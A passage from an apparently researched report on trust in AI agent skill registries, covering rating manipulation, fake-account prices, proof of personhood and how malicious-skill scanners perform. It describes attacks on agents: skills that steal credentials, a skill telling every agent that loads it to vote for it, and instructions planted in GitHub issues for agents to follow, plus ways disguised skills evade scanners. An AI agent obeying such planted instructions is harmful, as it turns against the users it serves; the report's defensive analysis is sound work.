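A registry could wait three weeks before giving anyone credit, but honest newcomers would then gain influence slowly. Ben's seven correct ratings would take 21 weeks, because he has to earn credit for each one before the next can count for more. Rating all seven skills at once wouldn't help, since the ratings would share his initial allowance. Three weeks would also have been too short for the malicious skill that Zenity says went undetected for several months.

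Once the registry learns that a skill is malicious, it could also take back any influence that the skill's supporters earned from it. This would protect later users but not those who had already installed the skill. After the Paperclip takedown, Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions might remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

Updates can also make a reliable recommender look unreliable. If an honest person recommended a Paperclip skill before it turned malicious, they were right about its contents at the time, and penalising them for the later malware would wrongly lower the registry's trust in them. The registry could attach each vote to one version of a skill, but then every update would start with no votes, and the registry has few votes to begin with.

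### One bad recommendation after seven good ones

Ben could also be an attacker who earns influence with honest ratings and then uses it to promote a malicious skill. In the example, his first seven ratings reduce Ana's total error by 0.62, and his recommendation of the malicious skill adds back 0.56. Her total error is still slightly lower than if she had never listened to him, so the limiter's guarantee holds. But the limiter treats every item as equally important, and a skill that steals Ana's passwords could harm her more than Ben's earlier ratings helped her.

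If a registry counted errors about malicious skills 100 times as much as other errors, Ben would need nearly 1,000 correct recommendations of good skills before his opinion had its full effect. At 1,000 times as much, he would need about 12,000. Few honest people would ever rate that many skills, but an attacker could automate the work.

People who correctly warned about malicious skills would gain influence faster under such a rule. But an attacker could publish obvious malware from one account and warn about it from another.

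Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that their limit covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. An attacker who understands the recommender might use one rating to mislead later predictions, and the limiter wouldn't count that damage.

### Could other sources of feedback help?

One person installs too few skills for a registry to learn much from their verdicts alone. Pooling everyone's verdicts would provide more data, but false accounts could then supply both the recommendations and the verdicts that reward them. A registry would need feedback that attackers can't vote on, such as takedowns, confirmed malware reports or its own test installations.

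Takedowns can show fairly reliably which skills are malicious, but they come late. In *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), an automated search of 66,157 skills in a 20 April copy of ClawHub flagged 2,473 as possibly malicious. After running these and reviewing the evidence by hand, the researchers confirmed that 627 were malicious. On 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still in ClawHub's records, 19 labelled "malicious" and four "suspicious". In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the researchers reported 157 malicious skills, and the platforms removed all of them.

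A registry would probably learn more about publishers than about voters from these verdicts. Two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. After confirming one malicious skill from the larger of the two, ClawHub would have had good reason to hold back that publisher's other 353. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that twelve accounts published the 1,184 malicious skills Antiy CERT counted by 5 February, and that nothing distinguished those accounts from honest new publishers beforehand.

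*Towards Secure Agent Skills* also reports that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated downloads and ratings, which Koi's account doesn't mention. If they did so with fake accounts, a registry could distrust those accounts after the takedown. But many malicious skills may have no voters to penalise.

A registry would have to learn only from removals with a confirmed reason. Between 22 June and 14 July, 1,601 listings disappeared from ClawHub, and publishers may have withdrawn some of them. Xiong and Zhang found that listings with more downloads were more likely to remain overall, but that among listings created by 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. A system that treated every disappearance as evidence that a skill was bad could therefore reach opposite conclusions about popular skills, depending on which listings it studied.

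Test installations could give faster feedback. Zenity's free service, AI Total, has a live agent use a skill in an isolated environment that contains false credentials as bait. The service records which files the agent opens, which packages it installs and which websites it contacts, and bases its verdict on that behaviour. Such a test can detect a theft that a user would miss because the skill appears to work normally. But the test has to trigger the malicious behaviour, so a test of the Paperclip skills might have missed the malware unless its task involved installing or starting Paperclip. A registry would also have to repeat the test whenever the skill or an outside page it relied on changed.

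No major skill registry appears to use any of these sources to weight each voter's opinion. ClawHub could do so more easily than skills.sh, whose install counts are anonymous.

Reports of bad skills may be the most practical place for ClawHub to start. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that any signed-in user can report a skill, moderators can hide it or ban its publisher, and people who abuse reporting may face penalties. It doesn't describe giving more weight to people whose earlier reports were correct. ClawHub has also had a rule that automatically hid any skill reported by more than three users, which would let someone with four accounts hide a competitor's skill. With an influence limit, four new accounts would have little effect, while someone with a record of accurate reports could get a skill hidden quickly. Moderators could check each report within days, so reporters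 would build a record much faster than people who recommend skills.

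## How much does a fake vote cost, and can the price be raised?

A registry that uses an influence limiter has to decide how many fake accounts to withstand, and the number an attacker uses depends largely on what each one costs. In some public registries of AI agents, a rating cost about a quarter of a cent in early 2026. Registries can raise the price of a fake vote in several ways, but most of them also make voting or publishing harder for honest people. A modest price can deter attacks that have little to gain, but it is much less likely to stop one that could steal passwords or cryptocurrency.

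### Ratings at a quarter of a cent

ERC-8004 is a standard for AI agent registries that run on public blockchains without a central operator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) studies these registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. An identity registry gives each agent a number and can link to a file that describes its services. A reputation registry records ratings, each with a number and optional tags for what the number measures.

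By mid-May the three chains had 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one declared service. Zhang and colleagues put the number of identities on such markets at more than 550,000 by October.

Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. The rule applies to wallets, which are blockchain accounts, so an owner can get round it by opening another wallet. Raters don't have to show that they have used the agent, so a rating costs only the transaction fee. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came without a payment proof or a link to a task.

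| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

BSC had only 76 reviewers in total, so about 45 flagged accounts wrote more than 28,000 ratings there.

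### What shared funding can prove

A new wallet needs a little currency to pay its first transaction fee, and the blockchain shows who sent that currency. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet.

This shows that the money had a common source, but the reviewers could still have had different owners. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can have the same first funder, and Xiong and colleagues don't describe a way of excluding exchange wallets. Platforms that set up agents for their customers could cause the same confusion if they also paid the first fees, because their customers would then look like one group. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.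 Xiong and colleagues therefore call the groups "candidate" campaigns.

The method can also miss real campaigns, because coordinated wallets may look unconnected if their owner sends the money through exchanges or other intermediaries (*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, 2026).

Shared funding is more convincing evidence that one operator controls a group of wallets when the wallets also behave alike. In one case on Base, an operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

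Some of the flagged ratings may not have been meant to promote anything. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, and nearly three quarters of these were a score of 70. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BSC. An automated rating service that uses many wallets could leave a pattern like the one on BSC. Its ratings might be sincere, but the registry would still count one party's opinion many times.

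### How many ratings it takes

The ERC-8004 contract accepts almost any number as a rating, and its summary function returns a plain average. One extreme rating can therefore outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

Suppose a registry prevents this by capping ratings at a maximum v. An agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to raise the mean to a threshold t. After k false ratings of v, the mean is (nm + kv) / (n + k). Setting this equal to t gives:

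k = n(t − m) / (v − t), rounded up

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 70 out of 100, an attacker needs 20 × (90 − 70) / (100 − 90), or 40, false ratings of 100 to raise the average to a threshold of 90. These would cost about 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum. The attacker might not need 40 wallets, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. For tags that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that a single top rating would lift the median agent to 90 on every chain. Five or fewer top ratings would be enough to lift 68–88% of agents to that score.

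They recommend replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. A median protects against a few extreme ratings, but an attacker with many accounts can sometimes move it more easily than the mean. If all 20 honest ratings in the example were 70, 21 false ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100, while it would take 40 to raise the mean to 90. So the registry also has to make each additional account more expensive.

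### Phone checks

Many sites send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors openly sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks these prices for more than 500 platforms. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025 and the cost of 40 verified accounts at those prices.

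| Country of the phone number | One verification | 40 verifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 | $197.20 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $129.60 |
| United States | $0.26 | $10.40 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $3.20 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A registry that accepts phone numbers from any country gets little benefit from those rules, because an attacker can buy numbers from a cheaper country. Governments can remove some of the cheap supply. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025.

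Platforms can raise the price too, by blocking virtual phone numbers, which are cheap to buy by the thousand but often recognisable. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another, largely because of the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIM cards. If buyers must also pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate makes each working account almost five times as expensive as it would be if every attempt succeeded.

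The price of one verification can still overstate what an attacker pays per account, because one phone number may support several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from 2013 and 2014 as an example. A code for a single account cost $0.14, and a SIM card that could verify at least five accounts cost up to $0.42. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), which together cost about half a cent. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with a separate code for each, $5.38 with twelve shared SIM cards, and $2.02 with twelve of the cheapest SIM cards. Assuming a separate code for each account would therefore overstate the lowest cost by a factor of 4.3.

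Making codes more expensive would not help in this example. An extra cent per code would raise the price for an honest person who needs one account, while the attacker would keep using SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number would work better. At the higher SIM price, it would bring the attacker's bill back up to $8.74 without changing what the honest person pays. At the lower SIM price, the limit would have to be one account per number. People who legitimately keep several accounts on one number would be worse off.

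A registry's limit on a phone number also doesn't stop vendors from using that number on other platforms. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge researchers, says that a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and that vendors recover its cost from the popular ones. A skill registry would probably be one of the less popular platforms, where verifications are almost pure profit, so vendors can sell them cheaply.

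### Older accounts

Requiring a minimum account age would exclude many accounts that exist only to cast a few votes, including the throwaway GitHub accounts that StarScout looks for. It would also give a registry time to notice that somebody has opened hundreds of accounts at once.

However, a minimum account age costs an attacker who plans ahead almost nothing. Under a 30-day rule, someone who opens 100 accounts a day waits a month for the first batch, then has 100 more usable accounts every day. Attackers in a hurry can buy older accounts, since some of the vendors that the University of Cambridge describes resell existing accounts or "farm" new ones by creating and maintaining them by hand.

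A waiting period delays honest newcomers as long as it delays fake accounts. ClawHub nearly doubled in size in three months, so a long waiting period there could keep a large share of its real users from voting.

### Votes from people who bought or installed something

A registry could instead accept votes only from people who can show that they have used what they are rating. The best evidence on this comes from hotel reviews. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, and Expedia, where only someone who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months could.

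They reasoned that small owners of independent hotels have more to gain from faking reviews than large companies that own chain hotels, and looked for differences that appeared on TripAdvisor but not on Expedia, rather than trying to identify individual fakes. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, compared with an average of 37 five-star reviews per hotel. They also estimated that a hotel next door to a small owner's independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, compared with an average of 30 reviews with one or two stars.

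These figures compare kinds of hotel, so they don't give the total number of fakes on either site. They also depend on the two sites' users feeling the same way about independent hotels and small owners. If Expedia had some of the same fakes, the method would understate the number on TripAdvisor. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that requiring a purchase reduces faking. A booking costs money, and a card payment identifies the reviewer to the site.

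Amazon's experience shows how sellers get round such a rule. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) describes about 23 Facebook groups a day where sellers recruited reviewers in 2020. Most of these sellers had the reviewer buy the product, waited for a five-star review and then refunded the price, sometimes adding a commission. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) lists two other methods that journalists found. Sellers sent parcels to random addresses they had registered with Amazon accounts, or took over reviews people had written about a different product.

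A seller who pays for purchases of their own product gets most of the money back. The fake vote costs them whatever they can't recover, such as the marketplace's commission and the reviewer's reward. If a registry keeps 10% of a $5 sale, a fake purchase costs the seller 50 cents. Buying a competitor's product to attack it is more expensive, because the competitor keeps the money.

The same principle explains a wide gap in Anduin's tests. Ramji and colleagues found that first place cost $0.017 under the weakest rating, which attackers could inflate by paying themselves, and $8,259 under the strongest.

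A free skill involves no sale, so there is no commission to pay, and anyone who already controls an account can install it for almost nothing. The closest precedent may be free phone apps. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers of fake reviews. Some sold reviews in packages of, for example, 50, and others ran exchanges where developers reviewed one another's apps.

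Checking for a real installation still helps because it stops people from forging counts without one. Honest users have very little to do if their software reports installations automatically, though this reveals to the registry which skills they use. The registry has to check the evidence itself. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Raters supplied these proofs themselves, and the contract never checked them. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the contract confirm a payment to the agent's registered wallet before the rating.

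### Fees and deposits

Attackers can't recover a fee that goes to the registry, but how much they pay depends on whether it is charged per publisher or per listing. Twelve accounts published the 1,184 malicious skills that Antiy CERT counted on ClawHub in February. A $5 fee would have cost those attackers $60 if charged per publisher and $5,920 if charged per listing. But at $5 per listing, publishers of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June would have paid about $326,000 in total, and most of them were giving their work away.

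Refundable deposits are easier on honest publishers. If money earns 5% a year, a $100 deposit held for a year costs an honest publisher about $5, while an attacker who is caught loses all $100. Some honest people still couldn't afford to tie up $100. The registry would have to hold deposits for a long time, since one malicious skill went undetected for several months. It would also need a fair way to settle disputes, or competitors could file false reports to make each other lose deposits. A publisher whose account was stolen, as the axios maintainer's was, might lose a deposit because of someone else's malware.

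Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters, too, put down a deposit, which they would lose after a successful dispute, and that the cost of a rating should rise with its influence. They haven't tested either idea. Even a small deposit would probably discourage a lot of honest people, who gain nothing personally from rating a skill.

A registry can require computing work instead of money for each vote, but attackers often have more computing power to spare than legitimate users. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of proposals to make email senders solve a puzzle for every message. The analysis concluded that the puzzles wouldn't stop spam, because spammers could use hijacked computers, and puzzles hard enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders.

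### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one. A registry that required it could give each person one vote, however many accounts they opened. Douceur's work implies that somebody has to be trusted to issue the credentials.

World, a project that issues such credentials, has extended the idea to AI agents with a tool called AgentKit, which works with Claude Code, OpenClaw and other agents. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that World demonstrated it by offering 500 hats that agents could order for their users, limited to one per verified person. All 500 went to buyers in four countries, and running extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. This shows the limit can work in practice, but people have little reason to attack it for a hat.

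Honest users must do more to get the credential than to pass a phone check. AgentKit's test version requires a verified World ID, which people get by visiting an Orb, a device that scans their eyes. In DefiLlama's interview *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer says future versions will accept other evidence, such as passports with readable chips. This would spare many people the trip, but World would then have to stop the same person from getting one credential with an eye scan and another with a passport.

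Real people can also sell their votes. The Amazon reviewers in Facebook groups were real customers who accepted free products in return for five-star reviews. With proof of personhood, a fake vote would cost whatever the cheapest willing person charges. That is probably more than the price of a phone verification, but nobody seems to have measured it for a skill registry.

### One person with many agents

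Suppose Ana runs ten agents that all use the same skill. If each agent can vote, her opinion counts ten times, and she could start a hundred more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person at most one main credential and linking each agent to the person who runs it. Other agents could then see when several reviewers all belong to Ana.

This works less well for organisations. A company might run a thousand agents on behalf of several hundred employees. Giving the company one vote would understate how widely its staff use a skill, but giving every agent a vote would let it gain votes by running more agents. A registry could count agents to measure use and people to measure approval, and show the two figures separately.

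An agent's owner can also be hard to identify. On Base, Nookplot's account registered thousands of identities for other people, while Olas, another project, kept 605 in a single contract. In both cases, the wallet that first received an identity would not reliably lead to the person in charge of the agent. Public links between agents and their owners would reveal which agents work for the same person, so a registry might prefer to keep the links private and publish only the totals.

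Limiting each person's votes wouldn't stop a malicious skill from instructing every agent that loads it to vote for it, because each vote would carry the credential of a different real person. AIR says that its test skill reached about 26,000 agents. To prevent such votes, a registry would have to ask people to confirm votes themselves, which would also reduce the number of honest votes.

### When an attack pays

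An attack pays as long as

k × p < G

where k is the number of false votes it needs, p is the price of each vote and G is the attacker's expected gain. On Base, the median agent with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. That money is only a rough guide to G, since an attacker wouldn't necessarily capture it. But if G were $0.70, even a cheap phone check would make a difference. At the US price of $0.26 per account, an attack that needed three accounts would cost $0.78 and no longer pay.

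Stolen passwords can be worth much more. In O'Reilly's test, the skill got about one installation for every 250 fake downloads. If each download had needed its own account, an attack at that rate would have been profitable whenever the average victim was worth more than the price of 250 accounts.

| Price of a vote | Value per victim at which the attack breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| $0.0027 (a rating on Base) | $0.68 |
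| $0.26 (a US phone check) | $65 |
| $4.93 (a Japanese phone check) | $1,233 |

These figures are rough because the ratio of 250 comes from a single test. At that ratio, a vote would have to cost $2,000 to make a $500,000 theft unprofitable, though few victims lose as much as the developer who installed the fake Solidity extension.

A high price also does little where an attacker needs very few votes, because almost any attacker can afford a single account. This is the case on ClawHub, where most listings have no stars.

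The price p is the cost of one vote, which can be much lower than the cost of an account. The 80 wallets on Base cast ten votes each, and at that rate a $0.26 account costs 2.6 cents per vote. Somebody promoting a hundred listings could lower the cost per vote further. A registry can limit this by charging for each vote or by capping the votes an account may cast in a week.

Raising p can make an attack cheaper if it drives away honest voters, because the attacker then needs fewer false ratings (a smaller k). In the earlier example, the attack costs 40 × p. If the registry doubles the price and the number of honest ratings falls from 20 to 8, the attacker needs only 16 false ratings at 2p each, for a total of 32 × p. Doubling the price helps only if more than half of the honest voters stay. Measures that mainly affect attackers, such as a limit on accounts per phone number, are less likely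 to backfire.

A registry can also reduce G by removing malicious skills sooner. Most of the Paperclip copies' installs came after they had turned malicious, so removing them on the first day would probably have spared most victims, whatever the attacker had paid to promote them.

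## Can automated scanning make up for weak rankings?

If a registry removes malicious skills quickly, attackers gain less from a high rank. Registries look for these skills with scanners, automated tools that inspect a skill and assess its safety. Scanners catch known or carelessly written malware with little effort, but they miss some malicious skills and wrongly flag far more legitimate ones. They can't make up for a ranking that anyone can manipulate, because a malicious skill that gets past them does much more harm at the top of a list than in the middle.

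### What the scanners inspect

In the first half of 2026, ClawHub used three main kinds of scanner. VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus engines, compares a skill's files and web addresses with known malware. A static analyser searches the files, without running them, for risky patterns such as code that reads stored passwords or installs software from an untrusted source. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to assess how much power a skill's instructions give an agent and whether the skill's description discloses this.

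Each kind of scanner has blind spots, as Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Antivirus engines can recognise a known password-stealing program, but they are poor at judging a plain English instruction to send the user's files somewhere. A pattern search can't determine whether a program that reads passwords has a good reason to. SkillSpector can overlook malware in bundled code. None of the three fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill.

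Antivirus engines are most useful on executable code, but much of the danger in malicious skills is in the text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* identified 632 vulnerabilities in 157 malicious skills, with 84% in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code.

### How registries use the verdicts

ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, uses a language model to combine the evidence into one result. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a finished audit is marked Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's contents and the access it requests match what a user would expect from its description. An honest skill that publishes posts may still get Review, because it can act through the user's account. According to ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*, severe findings can keep a listing or a publisher's future releases hidden until someone reviews the problem.

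The audit page now combines results from SkillSpector, ClawScan and Tencent's A.I.G scanner. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also listed VirusTotal. It is unclear whether ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal or only stopped showing its results.

skills.sh displays audits from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. As Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results, and warns anyone who opens one of these listings directly. Vercel also has Anthropic's Claude model read each skill that people install. Claude's instructions allow powerful behaviour but tell it to flag skills that a user couldn't understand by reading them, such as those with obscured code.

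skills.sh removes a skill from the directory completely only if it fails every partner's audit. A skill that two of the three companies reject can therefore keep its page, even if the site hides it from search. Anthropic is stricter with skills that organisations upload to Claude with scanning turned on. It blocks any skill that fails its scan, and users must acknowledge a warning before they can use one that the scan couldn't fully verify.

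### How often the scanners disagree

Xiong and Zhang compared the results of VirusTotal, a static analyser and a language-model scanner for the 61,990 ClawHub listings that all three had judged. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Only the language-model scanner flagged 15,874. A registry that blocked every flagged listing would block 39% of these listings, while one that blocked only those flagged by all three scanners would block 0.7%.

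Most flags were also mild. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and just one "malicious".

Koc and colleagues found similarly little overlap among 67,453 skills on 31 May, with SkillSpector as the third scanner. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and all three flagged 0.69%. Any two scanners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. (The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have an interest in presenting the scanners as complementary.)

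The disagreement followed a pattern, however. The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills that received each of ClawHub's verdicts.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

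VirusTotal flagged nearly three quarters of the skills that ClawHub considered malicious, while SkillSpector flagged very few. If ClawHub has dropped VirusTotal, it has lost the scanner most closely associated with its malicious verdicts. But those verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so the table can't show which scanner was right. A malicious verdict also doesn't always mean malware. For example, ClawHub gave one to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around bot detection.

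SkillSpector's warnings about dangerous code execution distinguished suspicious skills from clean ones better than its warnings about data leaving the user's machine. The code execution warnings appeared in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones, while the data warnings appeared in 3.9% and 2.9%. The small difference in data warnings makes sense, because a legitimate skill that summarises email has to send the summary somewhere.

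### How the scanners compare with human reviewers

When scanners disagree about a skill, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing the skills they disagreed on, the reviewers flagged 69 and cleared 111.

The table compares the scanners' results with these judgements. Sensitivity is the share of skills the reviewers flagged that the scanner also flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of skills the reviewers cleared that the scanner flagged.

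| Scanner | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 61% (53–70%) | 19% |
| Static analysis | 22% (17–27%) | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% (19–31%) | 15% |

Combining all three scanners helped surprisingly little. Xiong and Zhang's figures imply that flagging every skill that at least one scanner flagged would have had a sensitivity of about 65%, barely better than the language model alone, and a false alarm rate of about 31%. The reviewers were also concerned about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

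These rates may not hold for the whole registry. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276, because Xiong and Zhang needed listings whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. That excluded every skill published or updated since.

The rates also don't measure how well the scanners detect malware. The reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved a person's attention, including risks to privacy or money in skills whose authors may have meant no harm. A scanner designed to find malware could catch all of it and still have low sensitivity by this standard.

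### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. Suppose a scanner has a sensitivity of 61% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

- It catches 0.61 × 157, or about 96 malicious skills.
- It misses the other 61.
- It flags 0.05 × 98,223, or about 4,900 honest skills.

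Only one flag in 52 would then point to a malicious skill. This is an illustration, not an estimate of a real scanner's performance, because the 61% comes from human labels that covered more than malice and the 5% false alarm rate is an assumption. The language-model scanner that reached 61% had a false alarm rate of 19%. At that rate, it would flag about 18,400 honest skills, and about one flag in 190 would be correct.

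In general, the share of flags that are correct is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f is the false alarm rate and b is the share of skills that are malicious. When b is this small, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching the last few malicious skills. With a 5% false alarm rate, a scanner that caught every malicious skill would still be right only 3% of the time. For half its flags to be correct, the scanner with 61% sensitivity would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

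Checking the 5,000 or so flags by hand would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. Hiding every flagged skill automatically would avoid that work but penalise about 4,900 honest skills.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. The researchers tested only the 4,287 candidates they had selected using pattern rules and a language model. When they later examined a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Most of the missed attacks had triggers that hadn't activated during testing. But even with ten times as many malicious skills, only about one flag in six would be correct in the illustration.

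### Checking the flagged skills again

A second test can remove many false alarms before human review. *Do Not Mention This to the User* ran all 4,287 candidates in isolated environments, with fake passwords as bait. Only 762 did anything suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157, about one in five, as malicious. Each test lasted at most 60 seconds, so it could miss attacks that take longer to start.

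Another option is to look at the project a skill belongs to. A skill that changes server settings may look alarming by itself but normal in a server-management project. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found that the scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of the skills they checked. The researchers then sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged as risky, and used a language model to compare each skill with its GitHub repository. Only 15 of 2,887 cases still looked suspicious.

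That is good evidence that many flags are unwarranted, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were safe. To save money, the researchers gave the model only short extracts from each repository. Two people checked a random sample by hand, of which 18 repositories were still available, and judged all 18 benign. With a sample that small, as many as 15% of the repositories could still have been malicious.

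An attacker can also copy the context. The person behind the malicious Paperclip skills had cloned the entire Paperclip project, so the skills would have fitted their repository well. This kind of check is therefore better at clearing legitimate skills than at catching good copies. It costs about one cent per skill, or less than $900 for the 91,000 skills on skills.sh.

Better methods also find malicious skills that deployed scanners miss. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a new detector on about 150,000 skills. The detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them (65%) as malicious. Of those 400, 262 had not previously been disclosed as malicious and were on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, all of which already had security checks. The platforms had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared.

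### Between the scan and the installation

A scan's verdict applies only to the version scanned, and a skill can change afterwards. Vercel computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each skill's folder and has Claude review the skill again if the hash changes. But Vercel compares hashes only when it receives an install report, so at least one person has to install the new version before the review begins. The marketplace that Orca Security tested left a larger gap, because it didn't scan a skill again until its installs passed a threshold. Pinning an installation to the version that passed the scan avoids installing unscanned changes.

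Rescanning or pinning a skill doesn't help if the skill stays the same but a web page it relies on changes. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that AIR's test skill worked this way. Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub that fetched its financial recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice after people had installed it.

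Someone else can also take control of a skill's source. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory whose listings depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories that others could have taken over. Of these skills, 77 were on skills.sh, and the most popular of those had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the old account names to prevent takeovers. ClawHub largely avoids the problem by hosting skill files itself.

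A skill's behavior also depends on the agent that runs it and the text that agent reads. For example, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) rated a skill for updating a project's software packages as safe. The same audit noted that the skill reads search results from GitHub issues, where a stranger could have written instructions for the agent. Whether those instructions would do any harm depends on how well the agent resists them and what its host allows, and a scanner can't determine either from the skill's files.

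Whether a skill is acceptable also depends on the user's situation. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's overall verdict was clean because the skill openly explains what it does. Copying the notes might be fine if they are the user's own, but a serious breach at a company with confidential meetings.

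Finally, deliberately disguised skills have passed deployed scanners, both in researchers' tests and in real attacks.

### What scanning does well

Despite these limits, scanning is well worth doing. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports processing all 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one server, faster than any team of human reviewers could. Scanning also works well against attackers who publish the same malware many times, as the ClawHavoc group did, because a scanner that recognises one copy can find the others.

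In a small test reported in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran the scanner SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scan took about five minutes and raised 276 serious warnings. They read every warning and found nothing malicious, though seven correctly described risky settings or practices. When they planted ten malicious skills of their own, SkillSpector blocked nine. Real attackers may be harder to catch, since they can test their skills against the same scanner before publishing.

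However, scanners sometimes miss familiar attacks. One of the skills Unit 42 reported in May closely followed the ClawHavoc pattern from February, yet ClawHub's audit had given it a Pass.

### Why a high rank makes each miss worse

The harm from a malicious skill that gets past the scanners depends on how many people install it. On ClawHub, the average skill in the top 1% has about 40 times as many downloads as the median skill. If downloads are roughly proportional to users, missing one malicious skill in the top 1% does, on average, about as much harm as missing 40 with median downloads.

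Suppose a scanner misses 39% of malicious skills, and an attacker uses forged downloads to reach 40 times as many people. To offset that advantage, the scanner would have to miss only about 1%. None of the scanners that Xiong and Zhang tested came close to that rate, although their tests covered more than malware.

Rotifer, which makes its own scanner, reports that ClawHub's most downloaded skill had 311,000 downloads before the registry delisted it. That count probably includes repeat downloads and may include fake ones, and a delisting doesn't prove that a skill was malicious. But the count gives an idea of how far a skill can spread before a registry acts.

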